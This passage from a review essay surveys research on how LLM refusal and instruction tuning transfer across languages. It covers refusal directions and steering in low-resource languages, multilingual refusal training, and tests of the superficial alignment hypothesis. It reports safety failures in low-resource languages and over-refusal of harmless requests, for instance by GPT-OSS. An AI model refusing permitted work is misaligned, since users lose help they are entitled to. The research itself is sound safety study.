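s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. A higher score means the prompt lies further toward the harmful side.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers instead of thousands, and that μ_H is (4, 7) and μ_N is (1, 3). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.0, and the average harmless prompt scores 3.0. A threshold halfway between them, at 5.5, separates the two kinds of prompt.

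Suppose the averages in Amharic are (3, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 0.5) for harmless ones, which gives scores of 4.2 and 1.0. The scores are still well apart, but both are below the old threshold of 5.5, so the classifier would label both harmless. A threshold of 2.6 would separate them, but it would misclassify the average harmless prompt in the high-resource languages.

The real scores show a similar pattern. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, but usually still higher than harmless prompts in the same language. Aziz and colleagues measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. In those languages, the model therefore had at least some information about harmfulness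 that it did not use.

It is less clear how much of that information concerns harm. The harmful prompts came from collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones were general instructions from Alpaca. The two sets also differ in topic, so the direction may partly reflect topics such as weapons. It might be less able to distinguish a dangerous request about a chemical from a harmless one about the same chemical.

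### How far recalibration restores refusal

A model has no explicit threshold for refusing, but Aziz and colleagues could make refusal more likely by adding a multiple of the harmfulness direction to its vectors. Because v has a length of 1, adding λ × v raises the score by exactly λ:

(h + λv) · v = s + λ

In the example, adding 3v would raise the average for harmful Amharic prompts from 4.2 to 7.2, above the old threshold. In the real models, adding v restored many refusals, and lower-resource languages needed a larger λ.

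Adding the direction to every prompt would also make models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers trained a small classifier to decide when to add it. The classifier uses ten directions instead of one, all learned from high-resource languages. The researchers either calibrated it on those languages alone or added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They did not change the models' weights.

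| Model | Harmful refusal before (%) | Calibrated on high-resource languages (%) | With 64 target-language examples (%) | Harmless refusal, before and after the last step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8 | 55.1 | 62.7 | 13.5 → 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 | 24.3 | 48.0 | 5.9 → 6.5 |
| Average | 43.9 | 54.5 | 67.2 | 9.8 → 12.7 |

The average rose by more than 23 points but was still about 20 points below the high-resource level. Llama became worse without examples in the target language, so a threshold that works in German or Japanese cannot simply be reused in Khmer.

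The remaining failures had different causes in different models. With Gemma, 93.7% of them were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. With Qwen, 67.8% were prompts that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful, but the model still did not refuse them after the researchers added the direction. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two causes. The phrase "action failures" in the study's title describes the original gap better than the failures left after recalibration. In Amharic, more than half of all harmful prompts were correctly labelled and had the direction added, but Qwen still did not refuse them. It must have lacked something else, perhaps the ability to write a refusal in Amharic at all.

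Miao and colleagues found that some of the connected units active when a model refuses in English are also active when it refuses in other languages. They then trained Gemma 2 with English as the reference language, updating less than 1% of its weights. On one test, harmful responses fell from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili and from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali. This fits the idea that refusal in different languages depends on some of the same parts of the model.

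### Weaker signals in Bashkir and Tajik

The evidence looks less favorable in languages with even less text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts before and after Ivanova added a direction learned from English. The silhouette score measures how well harmful and harmless prompts separate into clusters.

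| Language | Complied before (%) | Complied after (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |

For each prompt, let a be the average distance from its vector to others of the same kind, and b the average distance to those of the other kind. The silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

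averaged over all prompts. A score near 0 means that the clusters overlap heavily.

Low silhouette scores are compatible with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found, because silhouette scores use distances across every dimension, while AUC here uses only one. Suppose that two prompts of the same kind (both harmful or both harmless) are typically 10 apart because they differ in subject and wording, and that harmfulness adds a difference of 2 in a single direction. Prompts of different kinds are then √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2, apart, and the silhouette score is only about 0.02. Scores along that one direction can still separate the prompts almost perfectly if they vary little within each kind. The ranking of the languages is harder to explain this way, and it suggests a weaker signal in Bashkir and Tajik.

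Ivanova also measured every language at layer 30, where the English signal was useful. The refusal direction for Bashkir matched the English one best around layers 35 to 40, and the one for Tajik around layers 20 to 25, so some of the apparent weakness may come from measuring at the wrong layer. Translation errors may also contribute. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, checked the machine translations, but those languages are of limited help with Bashkir.

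Ivanova describes the repair in Bashkir and Tajik as partial, but it was no smaller than the repair Aziz and colleagues achieved. Compliance with harmful requests fell by a relative 53% in both languages. In the experiments by Aziz and colleagues on Qwen2.5 7B, the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse fell by a relative 48%, from 71.2% to 37.3%. The methods differ, since Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to decide when to intervene, but in both studies pushing Qwen toward refusal turned only about half of its failures into refusals.

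### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, present a sharper challenge. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, with questions that native speakers had corrected or rewritten. They calculated the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts in English (d_E) and in each other language (d_L), and then how much of the English difference remained:

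100 × (d_L · d_E) / (d_E · d_E)

The earlier example uses the high-resource averages in place of English scores. The two kinds of prompt differ in score by 5.0 in English and 3.2 in Amharic, so Amharic retains 64% of the signal. The actual percentages were mostly below 10%, with one clear exception: Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

Like a low silhouette score, a small retained signal does not rule out good separation. Even a 5% difference could separate harmful from harmless prompts if scores varied very little within each kind. But some of the figures were negative. The figure for Amharic in Llama was −7.4%, meaning harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC well above chance for the same language in a similar model.

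Several differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. Aziz and colleagues used blunt requests from datasets of dangerous prompts, defined the direction from ten languages, and used layer 10 in Llama. Oppong and colleagues used questions from another dataset, defined the direction from English alone, and used layer 16. Neither study applied both measures to the same prompts, so the conflict is unresolved. Oppong and colleagues also warn that their evidence is correlational, and that models split Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the vectors for reasons unrelated to safety.

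Their explanation, which is close to that of Aziz and colleagues, is that the models represent the content of the questions but do not connect it to refusal. They describe a Mistral response that complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili. Together, the studies suggest that the link between content and refusal is weak or badly calibrated in some languages, but they do not rule out that information is missing in others. The superficial alignment hypothesis as a whole raises the question of whether such unused information counts as an ability the model already had.

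### English training against toxic text

None of these studies controlled the language of the original safety training. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) did in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, although they studied toxic text instead of refusals. They trained six base models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the non-toxic continuation more likely relative to the toxic one.

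They then gave the models prompts that tend to provoke abuse, in 17 languages, and generated 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

| Model | Before (%) | After English training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

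This is strong transfer from English-only data. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement in the larger models to QLoRA, which trained less than 2% of those models' weights, while the two smallest models had all their weights trained. The training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent and, in most of the models, less varied.

The researchers found 36 neurons in mGPT that promoted toxic words, often in several languages at once. English training made these neurons less active in every language tested. Suppressing them without any training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.175 to 0.032. English examples could therefore affect output in Spanish or Korean by changing parts of the model also used for those languages.

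The improvement was smallest in languages whose representations least resembled the English ones. Li and colleagues measured the resemblance by checking how often a sentence's vector was closest to that of its English translation. This rate had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. The study included no low-resource languages and did not analyze culture-specific toxicity.

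Avoiding toxic words may also transfer more easily than refusing harmful requests. A model can avoid an insult by making certain words less likely, but to refuse, it must react to what the user wants and write a different kind of response. Li and colleagues contrasted their result with earlier findings that refusal transfers poorly.

### RefusEU and 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) later compared English and multilingual training on refusals themselves. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages, including English, Spanish, Latvian and Slovenian. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, and DPO trains the model to prefer the refusal. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals no longer worked. The table shows the share of harmful requests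 that led to harmful responses, averaged over the 12 languages.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Training on English alone removed more than 90% of the harmful responses at both model sizes. Adding the other languages still helped the larger model a lot. Its rate of harmful responses was 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. Some of the benefit may come from the 12-language training set having twelve times as many examples.

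Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the balanced multilingual set as the best for both model sizes, but their averages support this only for the 70-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it did slightly worse than the English set. They also trained the smaller model on each of the 11 other languages separately. In seven of those languages, including Latvian (6.2% against 8.1%), training on English examples led to fewer harmful responses than training on examples in the user's own language. The model trained on Latvian, by contrast, gave harmful responses to 35% of English requests.

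After English-only training, the small model scored well on safety, but the share of its responses in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still prevents harm, though it may leave the user unsure what happened. The larger model almost always responded in the user's language.

These results probably overstate how well English works as a starting point for safety training. Meta had already trained both models to refuse, and traces of that training may have survived, so the English examples could have restored refusals rather than taught them. The preferred response in every training example was also a refusal, and a low rate of harmful responses does not show that the models still answer harmless requests. RefusEU treats Polish as low-resource, but it is high-resource by the thresholds that Aziz and colleagues used, so the experiment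 cannot settle what would happen in Amharic or Khmer.

### Newer open models

Some newer models refuse harmful requests almost equally well in dozens of languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) translated 200 harmful English requests into 59 other languages and made harmless versions by replacing the dangerous parts. A separate model judged which responses were unsafe.

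| Model | Unsafe responses in English (%) | Unsafe responses after translation (%) | Harmless versions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Olmo would look perfectly safe if tested only in English, but it gave unsafe responses to about one in seven translated requests. Llama was less safe in English than in other languages. A model can also have a low rate of unsafe responses because it refuses too many harmless requests, as GPT-OSS does. The figures for harmless versions of the requests probably overstate this problem, since safety experts in a small check agreed that a request was harmless only 65% of the time.

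Neuwinger and colleagues then used a larger set in 44 languages to train smaller models, first on a mixture of refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, and then with DPO. Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe responses fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, and it refused harmless requests about as often as before, but its score on a school mathematics test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. Olmo 3 7B's unsafe responses fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included, so refusals learned in many languages seem to transfer well to others.

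### Harms specific to a place

A request translated from English usually keeps the original's assumptions about what is dangerous. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in Hausa in which GPT-OSS 20B presented toxic local products as safe for people. The same model rarely gave unsafe responses in the 60-language test above. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help much when the request is innocent and the danger comes from a false answer.

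Neuwinger and colleagues also made versions of their requests that mention local groups, institutions or events. On average, most of the leading models were slightly safer with these versions than with the plain translations, so local references do not generally make requests harder to refuse. But when the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the names, fewer than half of the requests that produced an unsafe response in at least one version did so in both, so a test built only from translations would miss many of these failures.

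Models can refuse much less often when the harms are local. Aziz and colleagues tested their three models on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The models refused 6.0% (Qwen), 14.9% (Gemma) and 16.2% (Llama) of them. Recalibration raised these rates to 68.1%, 88.7% and 60.4%. Some of the prompts invite misinformation or too much trust in a chatbot, and for those a correct, careful answer might be better than a refusal.

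On the 1,316 prompts about regional sensitivities such as religion and separatism, the classifier missed only about 3%. But 39.4% of Qwen's responses and 49.8% of Llama's were still not refusals after the classifier had labeled the prompt correctly and the direction had been added, compared with 8.2% of Gemma's. The harmless prompts again came from Alpaca, so a classifier that flagged every mention of religion or separatism would have done just as well.

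## Tests of whether the ability existed before tuning

Tuning PaLM 2 on English examples alone improved its responses in Finnish, so the model must have learned Finnish in pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the broader claim that nearly everything else a good response requires also comes from pretraining.

Better responses in Finnish after tuning on English data don't establish that the ability existed before tuning, because tuning could have improved them in several ways. It could have taught the model a response format, so that it addresses the request, lays out its answer suitably and then stops. It could have taught a rule for choosing the response language, such as using the language of the request. Or it could have added new competence, such as a better method for solving arithmetic problems. A method learned from English examples might also help in Finnish, because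 the two languages share much of the model's middle layers.

If tuning supplies only a format and a language rule, a good prompt should work nearly as well as tuning. A tiny amount of added information should also be enough, and the tuned model should still fail at tasks the base model had no ability to do. Researchers have tested all three predictions, though often only in English.

### A rule for the response language

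Zhou and colleagues' wording of the hypothesis mentions formats but not languages. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* refines it by adding that a little multilingual tuning data also teaches the model "a simple mapping between input and output language". On this view, Llama 2 learned what Bulgarian text looks like from pretraining, and tuning teaches it to answer Bulgarian requests in Bulgarian.

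The refinement fits the finding that more tuning languages helped mainly on tasks where a model can answer in the wrong language. In the simplification test, Kew and colleagues also tried English instructions followed by a sentence in another language. These mixed prompts always scored lower than prompts entirely in the other language, as expected if the model had learned to match the prompt's language and was getting conflicting cues. But the refinement is an interpretation of results they already had, and they did not test it separately.

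*LENS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that language choice is separate from competence. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned, and split its internal vectors into a part common to all languages and a part that differs between them. They then trained the upper layers on 200 examples per language. The training brought the common part of the model's Chinese vectors closer to the English one and pushed the language-specific part further away, rather than teaching the model to imitate responses. The table compares the result with ordinary multilingual instruction tuning. GPT-4o scored the open-ended responses from 1 to 10.

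| Version of Llama 3 | Responses in Chinese (%) | Chinese response score | English response score | Chinese exam questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.8 | 2.72 | 6.99 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary multilingual tuning | 88.8 | 2.94 | 4.79 | 46.1 |
| *LENS* | 97.5 | 5.77 | 7.21 | 48.6 |

With *LENS*, the Chinese response score more than doubled while accuracy on exam questions stayed about the same, so the better responses probably drew on knowledge the model already had. Ordinary tuning also corrected the language of most responses but barely raised their score, so writing in the right language is evidently not enough for a good answer. *LENS* also raised accuracy on a pronoun test by 12 points, so it affected more than language choice. The model had already been through Meta's tuning, so the experiment cannot show which of its abilities came from pretraining.

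### A European model as a counterexample

Weber and colleagues concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis does not hold in general. They tuned two multilingual base models: a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining text covers 24 European languages and is 44% English, and Mistral's larger Mixtral 8x7B. One of their datasets, Lima-X, contains the 1,030 examples of LIMA in English and in German, French, Italian and Spanish translations. The other, Bactrian-X, has about 64,000 examples in each of these languages, with responses written by GPT-3.5. They tested the tuned models on 80 two-turn conversations in each language, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10.

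The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's English scores. For each dataset, the scores are averages across nine versions of the model, each tuned on a different language or mixture of languages.

| Type of question | Base model | Lima-X | Bactrian-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1.00 | 2.59 | 5.01 |
| Humanities | 1.00 | 1.74 | 5.15 |
| Role-play | 1.75 | 3.34 | 4.74 |
| Science and engineering | 1.00 | 2.11 | 4.65 |
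| Reasoning | 1.00 | 2.26 | 2.74 |
| Extracting information | 1.00 | 1.36 | 2.53 |
| Coding | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.95 |
| Mathematics | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Average | 1.12 | 1.98 | 3.50 |

The small, carefully chosen dataset barely raised the model's score above the bottom of the scale, while the large one raised it much more. Weber and colleagues therefore call this model a counterexample that needs a large tuning set.

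However, the two datasets differ in kind as well as size. To separate the two effects, the researchers cut Bactrian-X down to the size of LIMA. The 7-billion-parameter models tuned on this smaller version still generally beat those tuned on Lima-X, although the full Bactrian-X did better still. LIMA's failure is therefore partly due to its content. Its responses average 419 words, compared with 90 in Bactrian-X, and short answers may be easier for a weak model to imitate. GPT-4 may also prefer the style of GPT-3.5, which comes from the same company. The amount of data matters too, as it did for Llama 2, which failed outside English after tuning on LIMA.

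The scores by type of question fit the hypothesis better than the averages do. Even after tuning on the full Bactrian-X, the model could do almost no mathematics or coding, while its scores in writing and the humanities rose by about four points. Weber and colleagues suspect a gap in what the model learned in pretraining. They used a checkpoint saved partway through, after a trillion tokens, so some abilities may not have formed yet. The poor results in mathematics and coding are therefore compatible with the claim that abilities come from pretraining, but they refute the simpler claim that 1,000 good examples are enough for any base model.

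Mixtral did well when tuned on either Lima-X or the small version of Bactrian-X. Weber and colleagues infer that the hypothesis holds better for models that are larger or more capable before tuning, which is plausible. But they never tuned Mixtral on the full Bactrian-X, because full fine-tuning took too much compute. So although about 1,000 examples were enough to make Mixtral good, 64,000 might have made it considerably better.

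### Most of the gain from English examples alone

The same study allows a fairly direct comparison of English examples with examples in the user's language. These are the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter model after tuning on the full Bactrian-X:

| Test language | Base model | English examples | Examples in the test language | Examples in all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.16 | 3.25 | 3.54 | 3.88 |
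| French | 0.87 | 3.07 | 3.61 | 3.40 |
| Italian | 1.15 | 3.12 | 3.39 | 3.72 |
| Spanish | 1.08 | 3.00 | 3.41 | 3.64 |

English examples produced 80 to 88% of the gain that examples in the test language did. Most of the gain from tuning was therefore not specific to a language, which fits the idea that the model learned a general response format. Using examples in all five languages gave the best scores in three of the four test languages, but with five times as many examples. GPT-4 scored each model only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. For example, the model tuned on Italian examples scored lower in Italian than the model tuned on German examples (3.39 against 3.61).

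There is also reason to doubt GPT-4's verdicts. Twelve German speakers who work on generative AI compared responses from two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one tuned on German and one on all five languages. They could prefer either response, call a tie or reject both. On the first turn of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with them only 39% of the time. The highest agreement any judge could have reached was 59%, because the people agreed with one another only 56% of the time. On humanities questions, GPT-4 never agreed with the people, although they agreed with one another 77% of the time.

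Humanities is also where GPT-4's scores rose most after tuning on Bactrian-X, so the size of that rise is uncertain. But the people were comparing two fairly similar models, which is harder than telling a model that scores 2 from one that scores 5. So the advantage of Bactrian-X over Lima-X is probably real. The 39% casts more doubt on the small differences between tuning languages, although the people also preferred the five-language version in 63% of 242 cases.

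### Examples in the prompt instead of tuning

If a base model already has an ability, a few examples in the prompt should be enough to bring it out without changing the weights. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) tested this in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* using URIAL, which puts a general instruction and three sample exchanges before the user's request. They translated the samples into the language of the test. They compared the results with those from the base models without any examples and from the developers' tuned versions.

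The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B. The Basque tests used Latxa 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 further pretrained on Basque text. GPT-4 rated responses to 800 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and the table gives the average. The last column shows the share of the score gap between the base model and the tuned version that the three samples closed.

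| Model and language | No examples | Three examples | Tuned version | Gap closed by examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, English | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1, Spanish | 3.25 | 3.79 | 4.47 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1, French | 3.10 | 3.75 | 4.45 | 48 |
| EuroLLM, English | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 96 |
| EuroLLM, Spanish | 3.13 | 4.09 | 4.46 | 72 |
| EuroLLM, French | 3.06 | 4.12 | 4.43 | 77 |
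| Latxa, Basque | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 | 64 |

(The paper gives both 4.27 and 4.09 for EuroLLM in English with three examples. The lower figure comes with category scores identical to the Spanish ones, so it is probably a copying error.)

Three examples brought out much of the ability in every language, including Basque. They helped most with format and language choice. Without examples, EuroLLM failed to stop or wrote unrequested computer code in 19% of its French responses, compared with 2.4% with three examples. Its score for using the right language in French rose from 3.88 to 4.92, slightly above the tuned version's 4.88. In Basque, the score rose from 4.59 to 4.89, which was not significantly different from the tuned version's 4.93.

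The examples were less successful at producing detailed answers. Latxa's score for depth in Basque was 2.30 without examples, 3.55 with them and 4.44 after tuning. For factual accuracy, the scores were 3.39, 4.04 and 4.54. Three sample exchanges cannot contain the facts needed for 800 different requests, so either the model already had some of those facts or GPT-4 rated responses as more accurate because they were clearer.

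Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that the advantage of tuning is especially large outside English. Their figures support this for EuroLLM but not for Llama, whose tuned versions led by 0.77 points in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.70 in French. Some of the remaining gap also comes from using only three examples. With six, EuroLLM's gap in French shrank from 0.32 to 0.06 points, and with twelve its gap in Spanish shrank from 0.36 to 0.12. With 24, its Spanish scores collapsed, perhaps because the examples took up too much of EuroLLM's 4,096-token limit.

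Examples also brought out safer behavior. In English, Llama's safety score on 200 dangerous requests rose from 1.95 to 4.79 out of 5, close to the tuned version's 4.93. In Spanish, it rose from 2.28 to only 3.69 with three examples but reached 4.85 with twelve. These results are consistent with the finding that models often represent a request as harmful without acting on it.

Prompting with examples failed most clearly on a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which the researchers tested only in English. The base model scored 1.99 without examples and 2.70 with three, while the tuned version scored 4.20. The base model may have lacked the ability, or it may have been too weak to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Failure with examples therefore leaves the question open, although success is good evidence that the ability already existed. The tuned versions also had far more training than the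 English-only tuning in most transfer experiments, so the remaining gap between them and the prompted base models doesn't measure what English-only tuning adds.

### Changing only the output layer

Another approach is to limit tuning to a part of the model where it could hardly add new reasoning. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, left all the inner layers of Llama 2 as they were after pretraining. They changed only the output layer, the matrix W that turns the model's final vector h into a score for each token. The new scores are

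(W + ΔW) h

and the researchers trained the correction ΔW to make the model's next-token probabilities match those of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's tuned version. Whatever ΔW can reproduce, they count as superficial. These are the English results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | School mathematics correct (%) | Harmful responses (%) | True and informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 66 | 34 |
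| Examples in the prompt (URIAL) | 4.9 | 7 | 41 |
| Tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 84 | 42 |
| New output layer only | 14.0 | 0 | 66 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0 | 0 | 68 |

Changing the output layer reproduced all of the gain in safety and, averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Much of the difference between the base and chat models was in the first ten or so tokens of a response, where the chat model sets up its answer.

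One problem asks for the total price of donuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes sold by the dozen. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and calculated the three subtotals correctly as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The chat model got the sum right. So a change in style can improve reasoning, because a model that writes out its steps is more likely to take them, but it did not make the model's addition reliable.

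A purely superficial change of this kind would probably not transfer well to Finnish. The matrix has a separate row of numbers for each token, so raising the score of "To" at the start of an English answer does not directly raise the score of a Finnish word. Changes to the rows for tokens that both languages use, such as digits, bullet points and the marker that ends a response, could help. But the broad improvement in other languages after English tuning suggests that tuning also changes earlier layers. Those changes might add knowledge, or they might only affect how the model uses what it already knows.

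### Counting the bits

The output layer is a debatable boundary for what counts as superficial. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. They define the complexity of a task T at a score of δ, for a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

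where P is a computer program that can use the model. It may contain a prompt, examples for tuning or a set of added weights, and its length in bits includes all of these. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once it has access to a pretrained model.

The base model Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 BLEU on English-to-French translation. A program of 3,992 bits (499 bytes) raised the score to 34.43. The program is about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, far too small to hold a French vocabulary. With a program of 4,358 bits, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on school mathematics, where no base model had initially scored above 29.6%.

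Getting the best possible score took many more bits. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million for mathematics and 25 million, or roughly 3 megabytes, for following instructions that a program can check. After the developers' own tuning, 10,000 bits were enough for nearly the best score on either task, though the tuning data had included training examples for both tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer critics who object that scores keep rising with more tuning data. A model can make its first large improvement with few bits but need many more to gain the last few points, so whether tuning looks superficial depends on the target score.

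All these figures are upper limits, because a shorter program that nobody has found might do as well. The French result also comes from a base model that could already translate into French. There is no reason to expect half a kilobyte to help with a language that a base model barely knows, such as Icelandic for Llama 2.

Other work also finds that small changes can have large effects. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the gap between pretrained and fully tuned models. According to *Bits That Count* (2026), a few bits in a single example can elicit much of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability.

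Quick improvement is not proof of a hidden ability, however. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that an ability a model has but does not use can look exactly like one it lacks, if one sees only its untuned responses. They suggest following the whole course of training instead. Let ℓᵢ be the number of bits needed to encode the i-th correct response using the model's predictions just before it trains on that response, and L the average number for new examples after training. The information that the model has absorbed is

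(ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose that five Finnish examples take 9, 4, 3, 3 and 3 bits to encode as a model is tuned on them, and that new ones take 3 bits after training. The first two examples took 6 and 1 bits more than this final level, so the model has absorbed 7 bits. If the encoding length for another model fell slowly, averaging 2 bits above its final level over 5,000 examples, that model would have absorbed 10,000 bits. If both models ended up equally good, the small total would suggest that tuning had brought out an existing ability, and the large one that it had taught a new one.

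The total has to be interpreted alongside the improvement, because a model that trains on random answers and learns nothing useful also scores near zero. Donoway and colleagues also show, in simplified models, that learning a format causes a steep early drop in loss, separate from learning the task. Quick gains, such as PaLM 2's from forty non-English examples, may therefore come from learning a format. A more direct test would measure the loss on Finnish responses before and after English-only tuning, separately for their opening words and their factual content.

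### Translation during pretraining

Researchers can also look for abilities during pretraining, before any tuning. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved 200 copies, one after every 185 million tokens. Half of the text was English, and the rest was divided equally among French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They did not deliberately add parallel data, but some translated pages ended up in the mix by chance.

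Each checkpoint of the model was tested on translating single words, with five solved examples in the prompt. Early checkpoints mostly copied from the source word. Given the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) to translate into French, one checkpoint kept the first letters and wrote "irréparable" instead of "erroné". Copying sometimes works between related languages, but it cannot turn a German word into a Japanese one. The first correct translations between words with no tokens in common appeared after about 11 billion tokens of training. Accuracy was 32.1% and still rising when training ended at about 37 billion tokens.

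The researchers then looked for signs of the ability in earlier copies of the model by combining their middle layers with the bottom and top layers of the final one, without further training. With middle layers from the copy saved after 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through the run, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. The middle layers were therefore nearly ready well before the model's own translations were that good. The bottom and top layers, which convert words into the shared form and back, still needed training.

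This is good evidence that a model can learn to connect languages in pretraining, with no instructions and hardly any translated text, and that its output can lag behind what some of its layers can do. The evidence covers single words in languages that each had at least 2 billion tokens, more than Llama 2 had for Finnish. Whether the ability was "already there" at 18.8 billion tokens is debatable. The model's middle layers could by then support nearly all of its later translations, but producing them required the final model's other layers, which came from further pretraining on billions of tokens rather than from a few hundred examples.
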